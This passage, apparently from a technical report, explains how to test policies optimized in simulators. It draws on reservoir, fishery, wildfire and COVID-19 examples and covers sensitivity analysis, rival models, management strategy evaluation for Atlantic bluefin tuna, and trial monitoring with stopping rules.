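The weaker measure is slightly worse than a perfectly timed suppression and clearly better than one that is a week early or late. It resembles the cautious fishing rule, which gives up some yield in the best case but avoids much larger losses in the others. However, the comparison leaves out the burden of keeping the weaker measure in place for the whole epidemic, which a government might reasonably refuse to accept.

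The two approaches can also work together. Early in the epidemic, infections multiply by about 2.7 each week. A 25% cut in transmission lowers that to about 1.9, so a week's delay does less damage. Morris and colleagues found that the weaker measure added little to a perfectly timed intervention but greatly reduced the harm from a late one.

They also found that acting too early is less harmful than acting too late. An early start delays the largest peak, which gives officials time to learn more and respond again. They don't have that time after a late start because the peak has already happened.

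The model assumes that people mix evenly, which real populations don't, so the percentages are not forecasts for any country. Morris and colleagues deliberately chose a simple model to show that the danger comes from fast early growth and does not depend on complicated details. Their argument is convincing for plans that rely on one short, precisely timed intervention. A policy of repeatedly measuring infections and adjusting restrictions might be less fragile, depending on how quickly and accurately infections can be measured.

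Reviewers can ask for the same test in other systems. Developers could make every reservoir release happen a day late, or add 20% to the stock surveys that a fishing policy uses. They should apply the same errors to the baseline, because a simple rule can also fail when its information is wrong.

### Which information drives a reservoir's releases

Analysts can also apply sensitivity analysis to the policy itself to find out which information its decisions depend on. *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2019) did this for four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which protect Hanoi from floods, generate electricity and supply water to farms and cities. The optimized policies used the same information as the government's if-then guidelines and did better on every objective in the simulations.

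Water managers tend to prefer simple rules because they can follow them. Quinn and colleagues wanted to make the more complicated policies understandable too, so they calculated how strongly each release depended on each piece of information and how that dependence changed over time. Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, a training exercise based on the same reservoirs, teaches analysts to chart these changes with a local, variance-based method. Such a method can use the approximation

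variance of the release ≈ Σ (∂u/∂xᵢ)² × V(xᵢ)

Here u is the release, xᵢ is one piece of information, such as the water stored in a reservoir, and ∂u/∂xᵢ is how much the release changes when that information changes slightly. The formula needs further terms if the pieces of information vary together.

Suppose that on 1 August the release rises by 0.2 units for each extra unit of storage and by 0.6 units for each extra unit of inflow. Across the simulated years, the standard deviation on that date is 2 for storage and 1 for inflow. Storage therefore contributes (0.2 × 2)² = 0.16 to the variance of the release and inflow contributes (0.6 × 1)² = 0.36, so inflow explains about 69% of the variance. Repeating the calculation for every day shows when the policy relies on each measurement.

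An operator could compare such a chart with their own experience. If the policy responds mainly to one river gauge during the flood season, the operator should ask what happens when the gauge fails, which may be most likely in a large flood. The developers could then simulate past floods again with that reading missing or wrong. If the policy does not respond to the storage in a large reservoir when Hanoi is in danger, the operator should ask for an explanation before trusting it.

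Quinn and colleagues found that the pattern varied considerably with how each policy balanced the competing objectives. An operator therefore needs a chart for the policy under review, because a chart for another optimized policy could be misleading even if the two policies have similar average scores.

The sensitivity chart covers small changes around the simulated conditions, so it can miss a threshold just outside that range. It also shows what the policy responds to, but not whether the response is right. A policy can respond strongly to the correct gauge and still release too much water because the simulator models the river incorrectly.

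*Conflict, Coordination, & Control*, a 2021 presentation by Quinn, Reed and colleagues, examines when the system in the same basin fails across 1,000 alternative futures that varied seven hydrological and four social and economic factors. Flood failures depended mainly on the river's average flow and on how much it varied from year to year. Hydropower failures depended on the same two factors but occurred at the opposite end of their ranges. Water shortages depended mostly on demand from farms and other users.

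A manager who cares most about Hanoi's safety should therefore watch for different warning signs than one who worries about irrigation. The government's guidelines led to more flood failures than the optimized policies. But the guidelines don't cover the periods between the flood and dry seasons, and the researchers filled that gap with releases from one of their optimized policies, so the simulated baseline was not purely the government's rule.

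### Ranges that are too narrow

An analyst who chooses too narrow a range can make an important input look harmless. In the fishery example, varying the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.8 gave it an index of 0.37 for the optimized rule's yield. If the analyst varies it only from 0.7 to 0.9, the index falls to 0.06. The optimized rule also beats the cautious one in every run, because the range excludes values below 0.65. The analyst might then report that the choice of policy is robust, even though that result is due entirely to the range.

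Very wide ranges can instead make the optimized policy look fragile because of conditions that no expert considers possible. Domain experts can contribute most by setting the ranges, and they should do so before seeing which policy the ranges favour.

This choice mattered in a study of the Colorado River. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, repeated a sensitivity analysis with four sets of water conditions: one centred on recent history, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and one wide enough to cover the other three. The most important factors and the ranking of water users by robustness both changed with the set. A reviewer can ask for at least two defensible sets of ranges and check whether the preferred policy stays the same.

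Analysts also often vary correlated inputs independently. Biologists commonly estimate a stock's growth rate and capacity from the same catch records, and a high estimate of one tends to go with a low estimate of the other. Drawing the two separately produces many combinations that contradict those records, which can distort both the sensitivity indices and the share of runs in which each policy performs best.

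More recent studies address the choice of policy more directly. According to UC Davis' *Papers*, a publication list on water management, Mautner, Foglia and Herman (2022) examined how the relative performance of groundwater plans changes with uncertain observations and parameters. They allowed for the model's error, so parameter settings that fit the data badly can count for less than those that fit well. Sunkara and Herman (2026) studied how often to re-optimize reservoir policies as the climate changes, testing intervals of 1 to 20 years between searches and records of 5 to 50 years. A shorter record reflects a changing climate sooner but contains fewer floods and droughts, so the length of the record is also worth varying.

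### Mechanisms that no input controls

Most sensitivity analyses vary the numbers in a model but not its mechanisms. When Edeling and colleagues varied 19 inputs to CovidSim, neither scenario's range of predictions captured the recorded UK deaths well. Different settings might have fitted better, since simulated infections began to rise too late, and the strictness of the restrictions and the spread of the virus stayed fixed within each scenario. But CovidSim also had no explicit model of infection in hospitals and care homes, which accounted for a significant part of the UK epidemic, and changing the 19 inputs could not add one.

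*Coordination and control* (Rougé, Reed and colleagues, 2021) found a similar omission in a model of the Upper Snake River in the western United States. The model gives each of its 128 reservoirs a release rule that does not depend on the state of the others. Morris screening, repeated through time, showed that flow further down the river depended increasingly on upstream releases and less and less on the settings of the downstream reservoirs.

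Rougé and colleagues compared the simulations with what operators had done in real floods and droughts. The model produced floods and water shortages that the operators had avoided by coordinating their releases. When the researchers added basic coordination to a simpler model of the reservoirs, these simulated floods and shortages disappeared. Changing the numbers in the separate rules would not have added this coordination. Without the comparison, an analyst might have concluded that the downstream rules were unimportant.

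Small changes to a fisheries model can alter the choice of policy. *Navigating Deeply Uncertain Tradeoffs in Harvested Predator-Prey Systems* (2020) found that slightly different representations of a predator and its prey could change how the whole system behaves and whether a harvest strategy remains valid. A reviewer should therefore ask the developers which mechanisms stayed fixed throughout the sensitivity analysis. If an expert doubts one of them, the policy needs to be tested in a model that represents that mechanism differently.

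## Testing the policy in rival models

A rival model is a model of the same system that was built separately or has a different structure. It may include a mechanism that the original simulator leaves out, such as the fishery collapse in the earlier example, which no rerun of the original could reveal. The developers keep the optimized policy fixed, run it and the baseline in the rival model under the same simulated conditions, and check whether the optimized policy still does better.

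If the ranking reverses in the rival model, at least one model is wrong about at least one policy, and experts can look for the mechanism responsible. If the ranking holds, they have more reason to trust the policy, though how much more depends on what the models have in common.

### Choosing a rival

Suppose each of two models has a 20% chance of ranking the wrong policy first. If their errors are independent, both will make this mistake 4% of the time. If half of each model's risk comes from a component they share, such as the same tree-growth model, the figure rises to about 11%. A reviewer should therefore ask which assumptions, code and data the models share.

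The most useful rival model differs from the original in how it treats the mechanism that experts doubt. In the Deschutes simulator, letting fires burn scored well partly because of how the harvest scheduler set its limits. A rival with a different scheduler would test that result better than one with a different fire-spread model.

Separately written code protects against bugs. Two teams are unlikely to both make the mistake that stopped large fires from spreading east, but two models that use the same fire-spread program could both contain it.

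Models fitted to the same bad data can all share its errors. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) describes how scientists developing a fishing rule for southern bluefin tuna did not at first consider that the historical catch records were too low.

A rival model must also supply the inputs the policy uses. The wildfire decision tree needs only four, which many fire models could provide. A neural network that took all 13 million values of the Deschutes landscape as input might run only in the simulator it was trained in, in which case a reviewer could not test it in a rival model.

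### Management strategy evaluation

Fishery scientists have tested rules against several models since the late 1980s, first for South African anchovy and for whales. The procedure, management strategy evaluation or MSE, has these main steps:

1. Managers and stakeholders agree on objectives, and the scientists turn each into a measurable quantity. "Avoid overfishing" might become "the stock has at most a 5% chance each year of being below 20% of its unfished size".
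2. The scientists list the uncertainties that could matter and build a set of operating models. Each is a full simulator that represents one way the real fishery might work.
3. They fit the operating models to real data where they can.
4. Managers and stakeholders propose candidate rules, with advice from the scientists.
5. The scientists simulate every rule in every operating model, over at least one or two generations of fish.
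6. Managers compare the results and choose a rule, often after revising the candidates.

In step 5, the rule receives only the data that real managers would have. Suppose the operating model contains 10,000 tonnes of fish, but its simulated survey, which has random error, gives 13,000. A rule that allows a catch of 20% of the estimated stock sets the limit at 2,600 tonnes, which is 26% of the real stock. If the simulated fleet exceeds its limit by 10%, it takes 2,860 tonnes. The operating model subtracts that catch, adds new growth and produces the next survey. The neural fishing policies for three species described earlier received exact population sizes, so they have not been tested this way.

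Some teams save time by adding random noise to the true stock size instead of simulating the stock assessment that managers would use. This shortcut can change which rule performs best, as it did in a comparison by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) that Punt and colleagues report. Only 4 of the 18 evaluations that ICES reviewed had tested the actual assessment.

Scientists usually divide the operating models into two sets. The reference set contains the most plausible models, and managers choose a rule mainly by its results there. The robustness set covers harsher or less likely conditions, and is used to check whether a rule that looks good in the reference set fails badly elsewhere.

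Punt and colleagues consider management strategy evaluation (MSE) better suited to comparing rules than to predicting exact results. The ISC, a scientific committee for tuna in the North Pacific, corrected the 2026–2028 catch limits it had calculated for eight candidate rules for bluefin, but the evaluation's qualitative conclusions stayed the same.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets separate bluefin catch limits for the eastern and western Atlantic. One stock spawns in the Mediterranean and the other mainly in the Gulf of Mexico, but they mix in the ocean between. Scientists began an evaluation in 2014, and in a formal recommendation ICCAT (2022) adopted a rule with these objectives:

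- Each stock has at least a 60% chance of being large enough, and of facing a low enough harvest rate, in year 30.
- Each stock has at most a 15% chance of falling below a danger level at any time in years 11 to 30. The danger level is 40% of the spawning stock that supports the largest sustainable catch.
- Catches are as high as possible.
- Catch limits rise by at most 20% and fall by at most 35% from one three-year period to the next.

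The scientists' decision guide, ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022), describes 48 main operating models. They cover every combination of three histories of how many young fish appear, two assumptions about maturity and natural deaths, four pairs of stock sizes and two levels of trust in the length data. Each rule went through 48 simulations in each model, or 2,304 in all.

According to ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2022), the scientists weighted the models by voting on the plausibility of each assumption and rounding the results to the nearest 5%. Each model's weight is the product of its assumptions' weights, ranging from 0.75% for the least plausible models to 3% for the most plausible. Another 44 models made up the robustness set. In some of them, fleets secretly take 20% more than the limit. In others, boats become 2% better at catching fish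 every year, so their catch rates make the stock look healthier than it is.

Earlier in 2022, a meeting report (ICCAT, 2022) listed eight candidate rules that still had support. By October, four remained. One of the last two dropped was labelled "Artificial Intelligence". Its developers withdrew it because it did no better than the others. The table shows how the final four performed with a three-year cycle and a 60% chance of a healthy stock. The first two columns give the stock level that 85% of simulations stayed above, as a share of the level that supports the largest sustainable catch. A rule needs at least 0.40 in both.

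| Rule | Western stock | Eastern stock | Western catch, first 10 years (tonnes a year) | Eastern catch, first 10 years (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2,740 | 48,370 |
| FO | 0.42 | 0.41 | 2,590 | 47,150 |
| LW | 0.47 | 0.39 | 2,220 | 47,090 |
| TC | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2,600 | 40,400 |

LW and TC failed the safety objective, but both met it when the scientists simulated a two-year cycle, which lets a rule react sooner. They failed partly because of the cycle length, which is an administrative choice. LW missed by only 0.01, which is probably less than the effect of reasonable changes to the model weights. Punt and colleagues warn that high and low percentiles across a set of models are less reliable than medians, because they depend on which models the scientists include and how they weight them.

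ICCAT chose BR, which does not use a model of the stock to set catches. For each area, it combines five measures of abundance, such as larval surveys and the catch rates of particular fleets, and averages them over three years. The catch limit is proportional to this average, but below a threshold it falls faster. If the average drops to half the threshold, the formula gives a quarter of the catch allowed at the threshold. BR then softens every change by multiplying the current limit by the square root of the ratio between the formula's catch and that limit. If the formula calls for half the current limit, the new limit is 71% of the current one. If the formula still gives the same catch three years later, the limit falls to 59% of the original. A tighter cap on cuts applied in the first cycle. A fishery biologist can check with a calculator whether these cuts are fast enough for a collapsing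 stock.

BR's developers adjusted the rule until it met the objectives in the 48 models, so those models were not an independent test of it. They also tripled the weight of three western abundance measures to avoid a steep simulated drop in the typical western catch limit in the 2030s. The robustness set is closer to a held-out test, if the developers did not also tune the rule to it.

The 48 models are also less varied than one would expect from so many. The scientists fitted them all with one program, and only 32 needed separate fits, because the other 16 differ from those only in their assumptions about the future. All 48 assume two stocks. ICCAT postponed models with one stock, or with more than two, to a later round. If there is a third stock, the wrong rule could perform best in all 48 models.

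### Seventeen models of one epidemic

Epidemiologists tried a set of more independent models early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 teams to simulate a US county of about 100,000 people over six months. Their 17 models included simple population equations, simulations of individual people and a neural network. The teams compared four plans for reopening non-essential workplaces on five measures: infections, deaths, peak hospital use, the chance of a new outbreak and days of closure. The table shows combined medians, weighting every team equally.

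| Plan | Infections | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | about 16,000 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen immediately | 48,100 | 0 |

The models gave widely different estimates of how many people would catch the virus if workplaces reopened immediately, but all of them ranked that plan worst for infections. Their rankings were also generally consistent for deaths and hospital use, but less consistent for the risk of a new outbreak.

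Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings, because little was known at the time about how well the measures worked. But the plans differ mainly in how long workplaces stay closed, so almost any model in which closure reduces contact would rank them the same way. The consistency is weaker evidence that rival models would also give similar rankings of policies that work in different ways, such as closing workplaces and testing travellers.

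Some decisions depend on the size of a policy's effect as well as its rank. Staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak gave similar median peaks in hospital use, but the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11% under the first plan and 34% under the second. Most individual models would have given managers too narrow a range because they typically captured less than half of the combined uncertainty.

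The teams ran their models twice, with a discussion in between. In the first round, they disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under the plan that kept them closed throughout, because some had counted from the start of the forecast and others from the first stay-at-home order. After the discussion, they all gave the same answer. Another plan reopened workplaces when cases fell to 1% of their peak. The discussion revealed that workplaces never reopened under this plan in several models, so the organizers raised the threshold to 5%. When rival models disagree, a reviewer should first check that their developers understood the policy in the same way.

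Shea and colleagues compared the results with 84 real counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders. Those counties reported a median of 48 deaths, while the models' combined median was 73, with a much wider range. The comparison is reassuring about the forecast for closure, but it does not test the ranking of the four plans, because it included no counties that followed the other three.

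The study's organizers could not count how often one plan beat another in the same simulated epidemic. They did not ask how each model's results for different plans were related, because some teams could not start every plan from the same conditions. A reviewer of an optimized policy should avoid this gap.

The exercise took about two months, and the typical team spent 64 working hours on it. That is far more practical for most reviews than ICCAT's eight years.

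### The Forecast Trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows that a manager with several models can end up with a worse policy by keeping the one that predicts best, even when its accuracy isn't due to luck or overfitting.

In the first example, the simulated ecosystem contains striped bass, cormorants and three competing kinds of herring that both eat. The manager can count only the bass and cormorants, and must set fixed fishing levels at the start. Half of the score depends on conserving cormorants and the rest on catches of bass and herring. Model A treats the herring as one species but otherwise keeps the food web. Model B does the same, except that it leaves out bass eating herring.

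Model A accurately predicted that both bass and cormorants would decline steadily under its own best policy, which achieved 38% of the attainable score. A manager using Model A would see no warning in the monitoring data, because the animals would decline as predicted. Model B predicted too many bass and too few cormorants, yet its policy came close to the best possible result.

Boettiger then used a simpler fishery to find the cause. It has one species, and the manager sets a new catch limit every year. An exact method calculates the best policy for each model, so a poor optimizer can't be the cause. Model 2 forecast the stock much better than Model 1, with and without fishing, but its policy led to a smaller stock and lower returns.

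The growth curves, which show how much a stock grows each year at each size, explain why. If we ignore discounting, the best policy in this fishery is to keep the stock at the size where it grows most each year and catch that growth. The manager therefore needs to know where the curve peaks much more than how high the peak is. The invented figures below, in tonnes, exaggerate the effect to make it easy to see.

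| Stock left after fishing | Real yearly growth | Growth in Model 1 | Growth in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,280 | 640 | 1,350 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 8,000 | 1,280 | 640 | 1,250 |

Model 2's predictions are closer to the real growth in every row. But its predicted growth is highest at 2,000 tonnes, so a manager who trusts it fishes the stock down to that size. The yearly catch is then 1,280 tonnes, close to the 1,350 that the model predicts. Model 1 predicts only half the real growth, but it correctly places the peak at 5,000 tonnes, so its policy yields 2,000 tonnes a year. The manager who uses Model 2 never leaves 5,000 tonnes in the water, so never discovers the model's large error at that size.

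Which features of a model matter also depends on the form of the policy. In the earlier sensitivity example, the policy was a harvest rate, and the growth rate determined which rule was better. Here the policy is a target stock size, and an error that halves growth at every size does no harm.

Using new data to update beliefs about the models did not solve the problem in Boettiger's fishery. The manager began 99% certain of Model 1 and adjusted that belief each year according to how well the models had predicted the stock. After one update, nearly all the weight had moved to Model 2. Updating this way produced less economic value than ignoring the new data and using Model 1 alone. Boettiger gives the change as −58% with two candidate models and −32% with 42. The wording is ambiguous, but these are probably losses of 58% and 32%.

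That comparison favors the manager who learns nothing, because that manager starts out almost certain of the model that happens to give the right policy. Boettiger attributes the better result to a policy that reflects greater uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with 99% confidence in one model. The 42 models were also variations on one standard growth equation, so adding them gave the manager more parameter values but no new mechanism. Boettiger acknowledges that a more flexible set of models would have escaped the trap in this simple fishery, given enough data.

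Both examples show that good forecasts are not enough to justify a policy, but because they are simulations, they do not show how often the trap occurs in real fisheries. Boettiger expects the trap to be more common where managers observe only part of a complex system and have few actions to choose from, as in much of wildlife and forest management.

### Average, worst case or least regret

In the invented fishery, testing both policies in both models would have exposed the problem. In Model 1, keeping 2,000 tonnes of fish yields 640 tonnes a year and keeping 5,000 yields 1,000. In Model 2, the yields are 1,350 and 1,300. Choosing 5,000 therefore loses only 50 tonnes a year if Model 2 is right, while choosing 2,000 loses 360 if Model 1 is right. Keeping 5,000 also has the higher average yield across the two models, unless the manager gives Model 2 more than about 88% of the weight. Learning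 from forecast errors can easily raise Model 2's weight above that level.

The answer often depends on how the manager combines the models. The next table gives invented yields for three fishing rules in three models. Here, a rule's regret in a model is how far its yield falls below that of the best rule in the same model.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
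|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 25 |
| Moderate | 80 | 75 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 20 |
| Light | 50 | 50 | 45 | 48 | 45 | 50 |

The heavy rule has the best average, the light rule has the best worst case, and the moderate rule has the smallest regret.

An average makes sense if the weights are reasonable estimates of how likely each model is to be right. Equal weights are a simple default, but they favour whichever view of the system has the most models. If developers add five near-copies of Model X, the heavy rule's average rises. An average can also hide a disaster in one unlikely model, so managers need to see the result from each model too.

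Choosing by the worst case protects against such a disaster, but it lets a single model determine the choice. Suppose someone adds a fourth model in which the heavy rule yields 15, the moderate rule 10 and the light rule 5. The heavy rule now has the best worst case, although the results in the other three models have not changed. Anyone who wants a particular rule could get it chosen by adding a sufficiently pessimistic model in which that rule does slightly better than the rest. The fourth model would not change the choice under the other two methods.

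The bluefin evaluation shows a milder form of this problem. Five of its 48 models start with the western stock close to the danger level. When the scientists tightened the TC rule to allow about a 10% risk of falling below that level instead of 15%, the rule's western catch over the first ten years fell from 2,630 to 1,240 tonnes a year, while its eastern catch fell by only 8%. At the 10% limit, those five models, about a tenth of the set, largely determined how much western fleets could catch. The scientists advised managers to consider asking for a higher chance of a healthy stock instead, which reduced catches more gradually.

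Least regret is less sensitive to a model in which every rule does badly, because the differences between the rules are then small. IOTC's *Operating Models*, a training page from the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, presents MSE as a way to find rules with little regret in a changing climate, if scientists build more imaginative models than they use in ordinary stock assessments. But regret depends on which rules are compared. Suppose developers add to the table a reckless rule that yields 130 in Model X, 30 in Model Y and nothing in Model Z. None of the three methods would choose it, but it raises the moderate rule's largest regret to 50 and the heavy rule's only to 30, so least regret now selects the heavy rule. Least regret also doesn't protect against the Forecast Trap if managers have already discarded every model except those that forecast best.

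Managers can limit the influence of extreme models by agreeing on the models and their weights before seeing any results. The International Whaling Commission rates the plausibility of each assumption as high, medium or low. Each model gets the rating of its least plausible assumption, and the commission ignores models rated low. This prevents one far-fetched model from determining the decision, but the ratings depend on experts, who can dismiss a real danger as implausible.

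Another approach is to set minimum standards, as ICCAT did for safety, and then choose among the rules that meet them. Analysts can also look for the conditions in which each policy fails. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) tested 78 reopening plans under a wide range of assumptions about COVID-19 and found that plans with fixed case thresholds might do worse than plans whose thresholds changed over time.

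Whichever method the managers use to combine the scores, the reviewer should first ask for each policy's score in every model. In the table of three fishing rules, the case for the heavy rule depends on Model Z being unlikely. A biologist can examine the mechanism that makes the stock do so badly in that model and look for evidence of it in the real fishery.

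## Trial use, monitoring and rules for stopping

Even a large set of rival models can all leave out the same mechanism, and then only real use will expose the omission. Real use also shows how people carry out a policy, for example whether fishing boats keep to a new limit. But managers can't rerun real events as they can in a simulator, and mistakes do real damage. They should therefore expand the use of a policy in stages and decide in advance what would make them stop.

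### From advice to wider use

In the first stage, the policy produces recommendations from live data while managers decide as before. For a fire policy, one summer of this trial would show whether the 8-day storm forecast arrives in time and which fires the policy and the managers treat differently. It would not show which decisions were better, because if the policy recommends letting a fire burn and a crew puts it out, nobody learns how far it would have spread.

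Managers then use the policy in a limited area or for one season, and keep the baseline policy everywhere else. They should pick the areas at random from those where a failure would be tolerable, because the policy will look better than it is if they pick the healthiest lakes. The areas also have to be separate enough for a fair comparison. Lakes are usually separate enough, but a fire can spread from one district to the next.

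If the trial goes well, managers extend the policy but keep the baseline ready by continuing to collect the data it needs and naming someone who can switch back without waiting for the next annual meeting. Switching back doesn't undo damage already done, though. A fishery that returns to its old harvest rate after five years of overfishing applies that rate to a smaller stock. The developers should simulate a failed trial followed by the baseline and check that the stock recovers.

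### Predictions that can fail early

Before the trial, the developers run the frozen policy many times in the simulator from the system's present state and record the range of simulated values for each quantity that managers will measure. A 90% band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated measurements. The simulation has to include measurement error, or the band will be too narrow. *The 2018 Operational Management Procedure for the South African sardine and anchovy* (de Moor, 2018) sets out simulated ranges for future surveys and agreed procedures for departing from the fisheries' harvest rule.

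The measured quantities should respond soon after the policy changes, and differently to good and bad policies. Catch often does not do both. Suppose the managers of ten similar lakes, who use a harvest rate of 0.25, try 0.4 in one lake. In the fishery model from the sensitivity example, 0.4 is the better rate if the growth rate r is 0.8 and the worse one if r is 0.5. The table compares the trial lake with the others.

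| Time since the change | Catch if r = 0.8 | Catch if r = 0.5 | Stock if r = 0.8 | Stock if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +60% | +60% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | +27% | +15% | −21% | −28% |
| 5 years | +21% | +1% | −24% | −37% |
| 10 years | +17% | −18% | −27% | −49% |
| Settled | +16% | −36% | −27% | −60% |

If r is 0.5, the trial lake still produces the larger catch for about five years while its stock runs down. In that time, a manager who judged the rule by catch might extend it to every lake. The stock falls in both cases, so the manager needs to know how large a fall to expect. Even then, a survey with an error of 20% could not distinguish the two cases after three years.

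Counts of young fish can give an earlier warning. The commission that manages southern bluefin tuna uses genetic tagging to estimate the number of two-year-olds, years before those fish spawn (CCSBT, 2025). Fire managers could predict the final size of each fire they let burn and check the prediction within weeks.

A bad policy can produce exactly the decline that its model forecasts, so managers need limits on harm, such as a minimum stock, that apply whatever the model predicted.

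### How often a sound model raises an alarm

If the model is right, each measurement has a 10% chance of falling outside its 90% band. Suppose managers follow five indicators for five years, which gives 25 comparisons. If these are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

Managers who stopped at the first value outside its band would nearly always stop, even with a perfect model. If they stopped only for values below their bands, the chance of stopping would still be 72%.

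The next table compares three alarm rules for low values. The last column assumes that one indicator has really dropped, enough to fall below the 90% band in half of all years, and counts only that indicator's alarms.

| Alarm rule | False alarm within 5 years | Drop detected within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One value below the 90% band | 72% | 97% |
| One value below a 99.6% band | 5% | 44% |
| Two years in a row below the 90% band | 5% | 59% |

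Waiting for a second low year works better here than widening the band, but it delays the response by at least a year. False alarms also become more common if bad years come in runs, as they often do for fish. The developers can find the false alarm rate for their own system by applying the rule to the simulated histories and counting how often it goes off.

Managers can combine the rules. For example, one low value might lead to a review, a second might lead to a return to the baseline, and any breach of a harm limit would stop the trial immediately.

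### Exceptional circumstances

Fishery bodies attach similar provisions to the harvest rules they adopt. NAFO (2012), the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, says that "exceptional circumstances" occur when a stock moves outside the range of scenarios used to test its rule. The protocol for Greenland halibut, in NAFO's *Recommendations from the WG-RBMS addressed to the Commission* (2018), lists three triggers:

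- Within five years, more than one value is missing from a survey with a high weight in the rule, or more than two from a survey with a low weight.
- The combined survey index falls outside the 90% band from the main models.
- The catch limit did not come from the rule.

Scientists also use their judgement to assess individual surveys, the number of four-year-old fish and catches above the limit. For southern bluefin tuna, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2024), also lists changes in how the fleet operates. Unusually high values can matter too, because they may raise the catch limit. CCSBT set its limit for 2027 to 2029 after its scientists advised that a high catch rate in 2025 was exceptional.

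NAFO's Scientific Council reports each year whether exceptional circumstances exist and how severe they are. A joint group of scientists and managers then recommends that the Commission apply the rule, adjust it or set it aside. For Atlantic bluefin, ICCAT (2023) likewise has scientists check each year and leaves the response to the Commission.

An alarm doesn't always mean trouble. NAFO's *Report of the Scientific Council* (2013) compared three surveys with the bands from two sets of models and found that the survey value was too high in one of the six comparisons. The council advised that exceptional circumstances were occurring but raised no conservation concern. If the surveys were independent and the models right, the chance of at least one such alarm was between about 27% and 47%, depending on how similar the two sets of bands were. The 2018 protocol uses one combined index, which should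 reduce false alarms.

Managers may also keep using a rule after an alarm. By 2023, for example, too many Greenland halibut surveys were missing. *Exploring the effect of missing survey indices on TAC for Greenland halibut* (Gullage, Regular and Varkey, 2023) examined how much this mattered. According to NAFO's *Scientific Council Reports 2024* (2025), the catch limit changed by no more than 9% in the tests, so the council recommended applying the rule without one of the surveys.

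South Africa adopted its sardine rule in December 2018 and declared exceptional circumstances for sardine the same month, according to *A summary of the South African sardine (and anchovy) fishery* (Coetzee, de Moor and Butterworth, 2019). The latest survey had found only about 91,000 tonnes, below the simulated 90% band of 176,000 to 1,777,000 tonnes given in *A summary of the method used to provide 2019 catch limit advice* (de Moor and Coetzee, 2019). The survey may have missed some larger fish, but when the scientists raised its estimate by half in an alternative analysis, the total was still below the band, at about 136,000 tonnes.

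The rule could cut the sardine limit by at most half in a year, so it could apparently have lowered the 2018 limit of 65,000 tonnes only to 32,500. The scientists instead updated their stock model and ran one-year projections for several catch levels. They looked for a catch that would leave about 80% as many spawning fish in the west as there would be without fishing, and recommended a limit of 12,250 tonnes. By the end of October 2019, boats had landed less than 1,000 tonnes of that limit.

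The provision allowed a much faster cut than the rule did, but the range of survey results that would have raised no alarm was wide. It included 180,000 tonnes, although the rule's own emergency measures began at 300,000. The scientists also had time for only partial checks of the replacement method.

An exception can also become normal practice. *Status and Management of the South African Squid and West Coast Rock* (2019), by the fishing company Oceana Group, reports that catch limits for West Coast rock lobster had not followed the rule in recent years. A protocol should therefore set a date by which managers must restore or replace the rule.

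### Managing while learning

In adaptive management, people make the same decision repeatedly and use their actions to reduce uncertainty about how the system works, according to *Consideration of reference points for the management of renewable resources*. In *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna*, Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh (2025) apply the term to a harvest rule that sets catches from new data. Such a rule responds to the stock but, unlike the trial in one of ten lakes, doesn't compare harvest rates side by side.

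Suppose each of those lakes could hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. Once stocks settle, the trial lake gains about 28 tonnes a year if r is 0.8 and loses 45 if r is 0.5. If the trial shows that r is 0.8, managers can gain another 253 tonnes a year by changing the rule in the other nine lakes. So the trial is worthwhile overall if the lakes are alike. But the people who fish the trial lake would bear any loss alone, even though most of any gain would go to people who fish the other lakes.

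Adaptive management has often failed in practice, partly because the burdens of a trial come early and fall on people who can object, while the benefits may arrive after the officials who approved it have left. Those officials also have to admit in public that they don't know which policy is better. Under pressure, they may choose a change too small to distinguish its effect from natural variation.

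Monitoring may also lapse before the results arrive. One of Canada's halibut surveys was missing three values in five years. NAFO's rule could still work because it used several surveys, but similar gaps could ruin a trial that relied on only one.

### Where to experiment

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study when experiments are worth their cost. One operator runs many similar units, such as shops, with a policy optimized in a simulator. The simulator was right about the past, but something unrecorded, such as customer demand, may have changed since. The operator has four options:

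- keep the policy;
- keep refitting the simulator to the results of the policy in use;
- explore, which means trying other actions on any unit at any time;
- experiment, which means trying other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period.

Parikh and colleagues prove that if nothing has changed, no strategy can beat the original policy on average, so an experiment only costs money. If something has changed, the current policy's results may not reveal the change. For example, a shop that sells out of its usual order doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too.

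They construct an example in which the untried action improves by D points each period and overtakes the current one in period T₀. By period T, an operator who never tries it has lost, compared with the best fixed plan, at least

D × [(T + 1 − T₀) / 2]² − D/4

With D = 1 and T₀ = 10, the loss is at least 420 points by period 50 and 1,640 by period 90. Refitting the simulator more often doesn't help, because the data never include the untried action.

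Parikh and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such a hidden change without accepting some expected loss. Suppose a trial action costs at least $1 million when nothing has changed, and the manager runs the trial with a probability of one in five, accepting an expected loss of $200,000. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it can detect a real change at most 25% of the time, however good the analysis.

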